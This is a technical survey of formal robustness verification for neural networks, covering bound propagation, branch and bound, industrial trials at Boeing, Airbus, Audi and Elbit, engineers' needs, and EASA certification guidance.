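# Robustness verification of neural networks in industrial products: current practice and what companies need from the tools

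## What robustness verification is and how a verifier reaches its answer

Robustness verification is a branch of formal verification, the part of computer science that proves mathematically that programs behave as intended. Here the programs are neural networks, which compute their outputs using numerical weights fitted to example data during training. A verifier takes a trained network and a range of inputs, and tries either to prove that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in the range or to find an input for which it does not.

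A tiny change to an input can change a neural network's output completely. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a lightly vandalized stop sign that a self-driving car's vision system may miss. Nobody can define "a picture of a cat" mathematically, so nobody can prove that an image classifier is fully correct. Robustness requires only that two nearly identical pictures get the same answer. This requirement makes sense for almost any network, which is why, according to Albarghouthi, researchers have studied robustness more than any other property.

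### Local robustness and other properties

Most of this work concerns local robustness, meaning robustness around one given input. Take a classifier f that computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take also an image x₀ whose correct class is k. The classifier is locally robust around x₀, with radius ε, if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε and every class i ≠ k: fₖ(x) > fᵢ(x).

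‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. The perturbation set, the set of changed inputs under consideration, therefore contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value, including images in which all the pixels change at once. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce the robustness condition to a single number, the smallest margin in the perturbation set. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest competing score, and the network is robust around x₀ exactly when the smallest margin is above zero.

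Some networks output a quantity, such as the remaining life of a machine part, so a verifier has no classes to compare. For these networks, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula with a second constant, δ: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ. This means that changing the input x₀ by at most ε may change the output by at most δ.

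Local robustness is one case of a more general pattern. A property consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and it holds if

for every x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, has properties of this kind that do not refer to any particular test input. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 small networks that turn five measurements (distance, angles and speeds) into scores for five possible advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the system's own aircraft is fast. This property covers a large region of physical situations, and an engineer can read it without knowing anything about the network's training data.

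### What a test score and an attack leave open

A test checks only one input at a time, which is a severe limitation even when the perturbations are very small. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may rise or fall by at most two of the 255 brightness steps, it can take up to five values, so the perturbation set of one photograph contains up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

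In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for a network that classified 85.37% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, checked each image for local robustness against changes of two brightness steps. It proved robustness for 60.28% of the images, a share known as the certified accuracy, and reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 14.33%. Subtracting both shares from 85.37% leaves about 11% of the images, which count as correct in the ordinary test score even though the network misclassified some barely altered version of each.

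An adversarial attack looks for such failures with less computation. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the perturbation set and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the network's error, moving it back into the set whenever it leaves. A successful attack proves that the network isn't robust by producing an input on which it fails, but such an input may still exist when the attack finds none.

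Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 networks to misclassify secretly chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found the planted failure. That left 206 cases with a known failure that the standard attacks miss, so anyone who relied on those attacks alone would have passed all of them as robust. The networks are artificial, so the count doesn't measure how often attacks miss failures in ordinary networks.

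### The three results of a query

A query consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and it has three possible results. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the range. "Violated" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the range for which the property fails. "Undecided" covers everything else, including a timeout.

The tools print these results as UNSAT, SAT and unknown, names that come from logic solvers. They confuse newcomers because SAT means the property does not hold. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the competition's property files describe a counterexample, which is an input in the permitted range that produces an unacceptable output. If no input can satisfy that description, the result is UNSAT and the property is proved.

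The two definite results do not rest on equally accessible evidence. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A bare "proved" offers nothing comparable to run, so a user has to trust the verifier, and two terms describe how far that trust can go:

- A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" when the property is false.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the query.

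Soundness and completeness are independent. A program that returned "undecided" for every query would be sound but useless. By contrast, SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if the output range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, since the true output range may extend beyond what the search found. A complete verifier may still fail to reach an answer within a given time limit. α,β-CROWN is complete, but it left 14.33% of the CIFAR-10 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

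*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. Both terms describe the method in theory, usually assuming arithmetic without rounding errors, and a sound method can still have a faulty implementation. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported "proved" for every query in one benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues built their planted failures to catch such cases, and found bugs in Marabou and two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

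### Bound propagation

Sampling tests only some inputs, so it can underestimate the true output range. A sound verifier computes limits that the network's values cannot exceed over the whole input range. These limits may be wider than the true range, but if they satisfy the property, so does the network. Bound propagation computes them layer by layer.

Each neuron in a typical network does two things. It forms a weighted sum z of the values from the previous layer, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest version of bound propagation gives every value a lower and an upper limit:

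1. The limits on the inputs come from the property.
2. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. For the lower limit it does the reverse.
3. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the output.

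A network with two neurons is enough to see both the method and its weakness. Let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and let the property be "y is at most 1.5". The first neuron receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives −x, which also lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1 as well. The sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the limits do not prove the property. They do not refute it either, and the query is undecided.

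In fact, y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. To reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval limits describe each value separately and omit the connection between them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the term "false alarm" for an apparent violation like this, which no real input produces.

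Better methods keep part of the connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines in place of fixed numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases for a neuron whose sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0. Both cases are exactly linear and lose no precision. Only if l is negative and u positive, when the neuron is called unstable, does the verifier need an approximation:

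αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the toy network both neurons are unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so linear bounds prove the property at once, which interval bounds could not do. The lower limit on y depends on the slopes chosen for the lower lines. Equal slopes for the two neurons give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically.

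In a network with many layers, the CROWN method starts from the margin at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by whichever line keeps the inequality valid. It ends with a linear function of the original input, a·x + c, that is never larger than the margin. The smallest value of this function over the perturbation set is easy to compute:

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

If that number is positive, the network is robust around x₀.

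The precision lost by using intervals depends heavily on the network's depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced linear bounds with intervals for some of the inner neurons of digit-recognition networks. The final lower limit shifted by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The limits remained sound, but a limit that is off by hundreds is rarely enough to prove robustness.

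### Branch and bound

Linear bounds leave slack too. At x = 0 the toy network outputs 0, while the linear upper bound there is still 1. Over many layers such gaps add up, and sooner or later the bounds fail to prove a property that is true. Branch and bound, the method behind today's leading complete verifiers, deals with this by dividing the query into smaller cases:

1. The verifier computes bounds for the whole input range. If they prove the property, it stops.
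2. Otherwise it splits the problem in two. It can cut the input range in half, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases.
3. It computes new bounds for each case. They are usually tighter, because each case covers less ground and contains fewer unstable neurons.
4. It sets aside the cases it has proved and splits the rest again.

The verifier proves the property once it has proved every case. A real counterexample in any one case refutes the property (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). If time runs out first, the query stays undecided.

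For the toy network, one split at x = 0 is enough, even with plain intervals:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Limits on y | "y is at most 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | undecided |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | proved |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | proved |

On each side of zero, one of the neurons is switched off, so the calculation no longer includes the impossible case where both are active. If the property had been "y is at most 0.9", splitting could not have proved it, and running the network on x = 1 would have produced a counterexample.

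The method is complete because splitting eventually assigns every unstable neuron to one side. The network is then linear within each case, and a verifier can compute its minimum exactly. Basic bound propagation, however, cannot use the condition that a split adds. If a verifier splits on a neuron and considers the case where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, basic bound propagation still computes limits elsewhere in the network as if x₁ and x₂ could take any values in their ranges. Older verifiers used a linear programming solver for each case, which accounts for the condition but is slow. For the case where z ≥ 0, Beta-CROWN, developed by Wang and colleagues, instead subtracts a term βz, with β ≥ 0, from the function it is bounding. The subtraction can only lower the function within that case, so the resulting lower limit stays valid, and the verifier adjusts β to make the limit as high as possible. Graphics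 processors can do this for many cases in parallel. On a common set of CIFAR-10 queries, Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than the linear programming approach.

### Why the number of cases explodes

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the ACAS Xu benchmark, that a network with n ReLU neurons can have 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLU neurons, which is tiny by current standards, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the input range instead doesn't avoid the problem in general, because halving the range of each of d inputs just once gives 2ᵈ boxes. That is manageable for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but infeasible for the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

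Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, so cleverer programming will probably not avoid it either.

In practice the search is often much shorter than the worst case. Many neurons are stable over a small input range and never need a split. Some combinations cannot occur. The toy network has four on paper, but no input makes both neurons negative, and only x = 0 makes both non-negative. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Verifiers also choose the order of splits, for instance by estimating which neuron would improve the bounds most. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how tightening the bounds after each split slows the growth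 of the search tree. These measures make the running time hard to predict. On the same network, a verifier can take one second for one photograph and more than 1,000 seconds for another that a person would find about equally difficult.

Most tools therefore run the fastest steps first. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier that a researcher at RWTH Aachen University entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the query. A complete verifier would go on to branch and bound instead.

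### Shared formats, the competition and certified training

Verifiers from different groups can work on the same queries because they read the same two file formats: ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and VNN-LIB, the matching format for properties. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that VNN-LIB deliberately keeps the property separate from the network so that a verifier can work directly on the deployed model file. In VNN-LIB, the toy query would state that the input lies between −1 and 1 and that the output is above 1.5, and the hoped-for answer would be UNSAT.

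VNN-COMP, the international competition of neural network verifiers held every year since 2020, uses both formats. The organisers run all submitted tools on hardware of equal cost, with queries from researchers and some companies.

A developer can also make a network easier to verify by using certified training, which computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those bounds allow. Ordinary training reduces only the error on the examples themselves. Certified training lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs, and the loss grows with the size of the perturbation. Kaulen and colleagues describe this accuracy as generally far worse than after conventional training. In results that Ladner and colleagues report for one network design, the network trained for changes of up to two brightness steps classified 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and was provably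 robust on 66.04%, compared with 57.19% and 35.49% when trained for up to eight steps.

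## What companies have verified and what they say they need

Several companies have tried verifiers on their own neural networks, and the best-documented cases come from aviation. The companies ran these trials as research or to improve networks still under development. None of the publications describes a company using a verifier's result in deciding whether to release a product.

### Boeing's object detector and landing assistant

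Boeing developed two systems for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono et al., 2021) analyses both with the complete verifier Venus. Venus turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers. These variables record whether each ReLU is on or off, and the property holds exactly when the program has no solution.

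The first system labels ground vehicles and people in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft, and it should report anything else as a novel object. Boeing trained it only on vehicles and people and kept pictures of airplanes to test whether it could detect novel objects. The network has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. Its false alarm rate was 20% and its overall error rate was 30%.

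At first Venus could not even set up the queries, because it ran out of memory or time. The team rewrote this step to use the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the layer before. They then checked local robustness around 20 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly, with a limit of two hours per query:

| Radius ε | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
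|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks. Venus proved all 20 images robust only against brightness changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one of the 255 brightness steps is about 0.004, and these changes were about one-fortieth of that. At a radius of 0.01, or about two and a half steps, Venus proved none of the images robust and found counterexamples for half. In one counterexample, the network mistook a slightly altered vehicle for a novel object.

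The second system assists with landings at airports that have no control tower. Its network is far smaller, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. It estimates the probability of a collision from eight inputs: the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. If the estimate exceeds 0.75, a threshold the team chose, the aircraft abandons the landing and tries again. The last layer uses a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Venus does not support sigmoids, so the team compared the sigmoid's input with about 1.1, the value at which its output reaches 0.75.

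Venus answered every query in under a second. For all 50 simulated situations without a collision, it proved that the estimate stayed below the threshold at every radius up to 1.5. Of the 50 situations that ended in a collision, it proved that the estimate stayed above the threshold for 48 at radii up to 0.5 and for 45 at a radius of 1.5.

The network may have been right even in the few cases that violated the property. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that, as the radius grows, the perturbation set may start to include situations in which the vehicles would miss each other and the aircraft should carry on landing. They also changed one input at a time, since one faulty sensor is more realistic than eight. At a radius of 1, changing the other vehicle's speed broke the property in three of the 50 cases, and changing any other input broke it in one. A difference of two cases is weak evidence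 that this sensor matters more, but an engineer could follow it up.

Both studies were research trials. The landing assistant existed only in a simulator, which Boeing built as a simplified substitute for the real task.

### Airbus: aircraft stress and objects on the runway

Airlines usually schedule maintenance on the cautious assumption that the whole fleet has undergone similar wear. Simulating the stress on each aircraft would allow a more precise schedule, but it takes too much computing power for everyday use. Airbus is developing surrogate networks, which imitate these slow simulations. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, checked five early versions, which predict 81 stress values from 216 load measurements.

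Similar loads should produce similar stresses. The team let every load x change by up to 5% and required each of the 81 predictions to satisfy

- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1, if |fᵢ(x)| is at most 10;
- |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)|, if |fᵢ(x)| is above 10.

A predicted stress of 100 must stay between 95 and 105, and a prediction of 2 must stay between 1 and 3. Small values have a fixed allowance because 5% of a number near zero is almost nothing. Airbus calls the property the "bow tie" after the shape of these limits on a graph. Specialists in aircraft structures supplied the safety requirements on which the limits are based.

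Airbus had previously tested stability by sampling random points near each input. With 216 inputs, this took a lot of computing and still covered only part of the range. The new procedure first runs a PGD attack, then the bound propagation method CROWN on whatever the attack has not broken, and finally a complete MILP verifier on the remainder. The team applied it to 1,000 test points. The table shows the results for two of the networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and one for 500:

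| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Violated (attack) | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the MILP verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Total time | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time with the MILP verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The procedure decided every query on a single desktop-class processor. Almost 45% of the test points were unstable, and longer training did not help. The violations occurred almost entirely at stresses above 10. The formula may partly explain this, because the permitted deviation falls from 1 to about 0.5 as the stress passes 10. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that training should include stability as a goal and that Airbus should examine whether looser limits would be acceptable.

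The networks were research prototypes, and Airbus was using verification as a development aid, to improve the later models intended for maintenance. Ducoffe and colleagues also cite a related case in which Collins Aerospace, working with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components.

Airbus's other published case concerns taxiing, when pilots have to watch for objects on the ground while managing the aircraft. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, checked a network that sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 85.3% of the test images correctly. For the 1,145 correctly classified images, the team used the verifier Marabou to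 measure robustness to three kinds of change:

- Noise changes each pixel independently, within a limit.
- Brightness adds the same amount to every pixel.
- Contrast stretches or shrinks every pixel's distance from a fixed average.

They wanted results for many combinations of noise and brightness, and each query could take up to 22,500 seconds (more than six hours). A counterexample within a small range also lies within every larger range that contains it, and a proof for a large range covers every smaller range inside it. On a grid with noise along one side and brightness along the other, the proved and violated combinations therefore meet along a staircase-shaped boundary. The algorithm follows this boundary and fills in the rest of the grid without running the verifier, which avoided 59% of the queries. Even so, the analysis of 48 images did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per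 image.

The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since engineers can filter out some camera noise but cannot predict outdoor light. Part of the result holds for any network, because brightening every pixel by 0.1 is one of the changes that noise of size 0.1 allows. No network can therefore be more robust to noise than to a brightness change of the same size. Verification added a measurement of how large the gap is.

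Here too, verification was a development aid. The team states that Airbus will not use these networks in products as they are and is developing more robust ones with the help of such analyses.

### Automated parking with Audi

*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking* (Bellotti, Berta and colleagues) describes how the University of Genoa, the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid and Audi tested robustness verification on a neural network that parks a car. The network learned by trial and error in the driving simulator CARLA, where it parked successfully 96% of the time. It receives distances from 61 laser beams and some signals from the car, covering the last five time steps, and controls the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction of a simulated Audi e-tron.

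The team chose three situations with a risk of collision, such as a parked car on either side of the space, and described two dangerous actions for each. One was a throttle of at least 0.9 with the steering at −0.75 or below, which means accelerating hard to the left. Marabou returned UNSAT for all six combinations, so the network did not choose these actions in those situations.

These results give little information about robustness. Each situation was a single recorded input, and running the network once on that input would have given the same answer. The team then added random noise to the laser signals and repeated each test 1,000 times, which is again sampling. In one of these tests, 11% of the noisy inputs led to the dangerous action. At high noise levels the simulated car often stayed where it was, although nobody had trained it to. A real car could use such a pause to ask the driver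 to take over.

Bellotti and colleagues used a verifier in a research trial but left the verification of whole input ranges to future work. Their trial shows that using a verifier does not by itself produce a guarantee about a range of conditions.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026 and from other industries

In the most recent company case, the defence company Elbit Systems worked with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to verify a wildfire detector for aircraft. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) explains that Elbit uses the counterexamples to decide what training data to add, so verification is again a development aid.

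The newest work on cars comes from a university. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small steering networks in the CARLA simulator and checked them against fog, night and low sun. For each position on the road, they took one clear and one degraded image and used bound propagation to calculate how far the steering could drift across all blends of the two at once. The method identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear images would fail, without another simulated drive. Ghalan and colleagues write that "automotive validation has barely begun to adopt" this method.

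The Italian company Abinsula is developing an electronic rear-view mirror that combines the images from four cameras and warns the driver of hazards. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) considered YOLO, a popular type of object detector, close to ideal for the task. The version they looked at had 109 convolutional layers, whereas the networks in the 2021 verifier competition had up to 11, so the company's preferred design could not be verified with the tools of the time. They planned to shrink the network, to verify only the parts that matter most, or to extend the verifiers. Tools have improved since then.

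Other industries offer research and proposals, with little sign of verifiers in use on products:

- In telecommunications, neural networks can control parts of a mobile network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) describes direct verification of such controllers as less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour, and names scalability as a recurring limit. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025) adds two demands specific to the industry. Verification has to work across equipment from several vendors, and it has to be fast enough for the control decisions it checks.
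- In energy, networks can replace slow calculations of how power should flow through a grid. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that exact MILP methods usually work only for moderately sized networks under linear constraints. The physics of a real grid is not linear.
- In rail, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) deals with validating trains that use AI. A safety shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions, so part of the assurance comes from outside the network.
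- In chip design, *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) addresses networks built as analog circuits, in which small manufacturing differences alter the computation.

There appears to be no comparable case of a company verifying a neural network in a medical device. Some companies, particularly in defence, may verify networks without publishing the results, so the published cases cannot show how common the practice is.

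Statistical validation is also an alternative to formal proof. *Towards certification* (2024) predicts how close aircraft parts come to failure under the loads of flight manoeuvres, a problem similar to that of Airbus's surrogate networks. For certification, it uses a statistical validation procedure, which can estimate how often and how badly a network errs but does not cover every input in a range.

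### What engineers in these projects ask for

Companies most often ask for tools that can verify larger networks. Kouvaros and colleagues, several of whom worked at Boeing, call scalability the biggest challenge because industrial networks often have hundreds of thousands or even millions of parameters. Scaling is harder when engineers want to check the whole system, in which the network's output affects its next input. Elboher and colleagues, writing with Airbus, also call limited scalability a significant challenge. Refaeli and colleagues state that verification needs more work before it can join the standard development pipeline, because industrial networks are often larger than the ones they studied.

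Engineers also want properties that describe their product better than local robustness does. Kouvaros and colleagues ask for richer specifications, especially for systems that interpret images. Airbus's bow tie and its brightness and contrast checks are attempts to meet this need.

Another obstacle is that few product teams have specialists in both verification and neural networks. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an experience report, says that designing networks that are easy to verify is an open problem that requires both kinds of specialist.

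These statements come from people who had already decided to try verification, and most of them wrote with researchers who build verifiers. Such researchers already work on the problem of size. A company that gave up because it could not interpret a tool's output would probably not have published a paper about it.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier and more systematic study of the car industry. It combined monthly workshops with Swedish specialists, a literature review and a survey of practitioners outside the project. The project's partners included the truck maker AB Volvo and the separate company Volvo Cars. The participants confirmed that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, fits neural networks badly. The standard relies on methods such as reviewing source code line by line, but a network's behaviour comes from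 its weights, which may number in the hundreds of millions.

Borg and colleagues recommend learning from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation, and building "safety cages" that monitor a network from outside. These are ways to make the surrounding system safe, and they do not include proofs about the network itself. The project predates most of today's tools, so it is better evidence of the car industry's general problem than of what the industry would want from a current verifier.

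### What users of other verification tools report

No survey of people who use neural network verifiers appears to exist. The closest studies cover attacks on machine learning. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes interviews with industry professionals about their security concerns and builds on two earlier studies. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of the engineers lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 practitioners and found that they had little awareness of the threats because their priority was making the product work. Many potential users of a verifier may therefore not yet see robustness as their problem.

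Researchers know much more about the users of formal methods for ordinary software. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a study at Bosch, lists earlier surveys of 31 people in aerospace and 44 in the railway field, among others. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence. In deductive verification, an engineer writes what a program should do, and a tool helps prove that the code does it. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people who use such tools and analysed 29 of the interviews.

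Participants raised these points, among others:

| Point | Participants (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification is worthwhile mainly for critical software | 22 |
| It requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Slow tools are a problem | 16 |
| Explaining the work to non-specialists is difficult | 15 |
| It should be combined with testing or other methods | 13 |
| Keeping proofs up to date is an open problem | 12 |
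| It works only if the requirements are well defined | 11 |
| Counterexamples help when a proof fails | 10 |

The numbers count the people who raised a point in conversation, and others might have agreed if the interviewers had asked. The group was also unusual, since only nine of the 30 worked in industry and 17 helped to develop tools they used. However, 27 of the interviews covered projects in companies or with industrial partners.

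Some of these findings do not apply to neural networks. Twelve participants named the proof as one of the hardest parts because they had to plan it and guide the tool through it. A neural network verifier does this automatically once it has a network and a property. Users of deductive tools also struggle with features of ordinary code, such as loops, that a typical feed-forward network does not have.

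Diagnosing a failed verification is hard for neural networks in almost the same way as for other software. One participant told Brugger and colleagues that when a proof fails, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the tool, the solver behind it or the software. Nine participants described their tools as black boxes. Similarly, when a neural network verifier leaves a query undecided, the network may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose. Neural network verifiers already supply the counterexamples that ten participants valued, but an engineer cannot trace a counterexample to a faulty line of code.

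Studies of two other kinds of tool had similar results. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of programs that check security protocols. The users had trouble working out why a check was slow or never finished, and asked for diagnostics they could act on. *SoK* (2026) surveyed people who work with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. These respondents cared as much about how a tool reports its findings as about what it finds. They rated many tools as helpful but said they took a lot of effort to integrate.

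Coping with updates probably matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software. A programmer who changes one function may have to repair only the proofs that depend on it, although eight of the participants complained that small changes broke proofs unpredictably. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so an old proof may not apply to any part of the new version. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that provable robustness varies greatly even between networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. A company therefore cannot assume that a retrained network will be about as robust as the old one.

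Workflow matters in both fields because engineers already have tools and habits. Eleven of the participants had used automatic checks that run whenever the code changes, and valued them for catching new errors. These checks have to return results quickly. Some participants were annoyed when deductive tools took ten seconds, and Airbus's runway queries could run for hours.

The evidence for the five main needs is uneven. Companies that have tried neural network verifiers repeatedly say they need tools that can handle larger networks. The evidence for needing usable failure reports and tolerance to updates comes mainly from users of other tools, and a survey of neural network engineers could change how these needs rank.

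| Need | What users want | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Verifiers that can handle the networks companies actually use | Company projects: Kouvaros and colleagues; Elboher and colleagues; Refaeli and colleagues; Eramo and colleagues |
| Usable failure reports | A clear cause for a failed or unfinished check, and a hint about what to do next | Other tools: Brugger and colleagues; *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*; *SoK* |
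| Pipeline fit | Checks that run within existing tools and working habits | Company project: Refaeli and colleagues. Other tools: Brugger and colleagues; *SoK* |
| Tolerance to updates | Results that are cheap to renew after a change | Other tools: Brugger and colleagues; *SoK*. Research on networks: *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* |
| Trust in the result | Sound answers, with assumptions that people outside the field can understand | Company project: Ducoffe and colleagues. Other tools: Brugger and colleagues |

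## What regulators and standards ask for as evidence of robustness

Aviation rules give companies the clearest reason to verify neural networks, because a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before a new system can fly. Europe's rules for neural networks in aircraft are still in draft. The drafts call for evidence of robustness from companies but mostly do not specify whether it should come from tests or proofs.

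### Why conventional software rules are not enough

Approval of ordinary aircraft software depends largely on the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Developers trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests have run the code. In the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) explains why neither step helps with a neural network. No single weight or line of code corresponds to a requirement, and a few tests are enough to run all of a network's code. A network could pass both checks and still have learned unintended behaviour during training.

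Cofer gives the example of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction at a distance of less than 2,750 metres. It also revealed an unintended behaviour: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Similarly, *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from the British regulator, the CAA, concludes that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. It draws on the framework of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

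Aviation regulators are already familiar with formal proof. EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published its *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* in 2012. The supplement sets out how developers of conventional software can use formal methods as verification evidence. Regulators have not yet settled how far they will accept such evidence for neural networks.

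### EASA's learning assurance

EASA addresses the gap with "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished network, which it first developed with the Zurich start-up Daedalean. The current version is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. It consists of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA describes the document as usable but not yet definitive guidance.

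EASA's vocabulary differs from that of verification research. EASA uses "stability" for the effect of small fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions such as fog or snow. A proof of local robustness, as researchers use the term, is therefore mostly evidence of stability. The distinction is not firm, since EASA places adversarial inputs under robustness and Cofer places them under stability. A company that submits a proof needs to state which objective the proof is meant to support.

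These objectives matter most for verification. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the product has to work.

| Objective | What the applicant should verify | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements |
| LM-12 | The trained network is stable across the whole ODD | Verification cases with realistic fluctuations, including edge cases |
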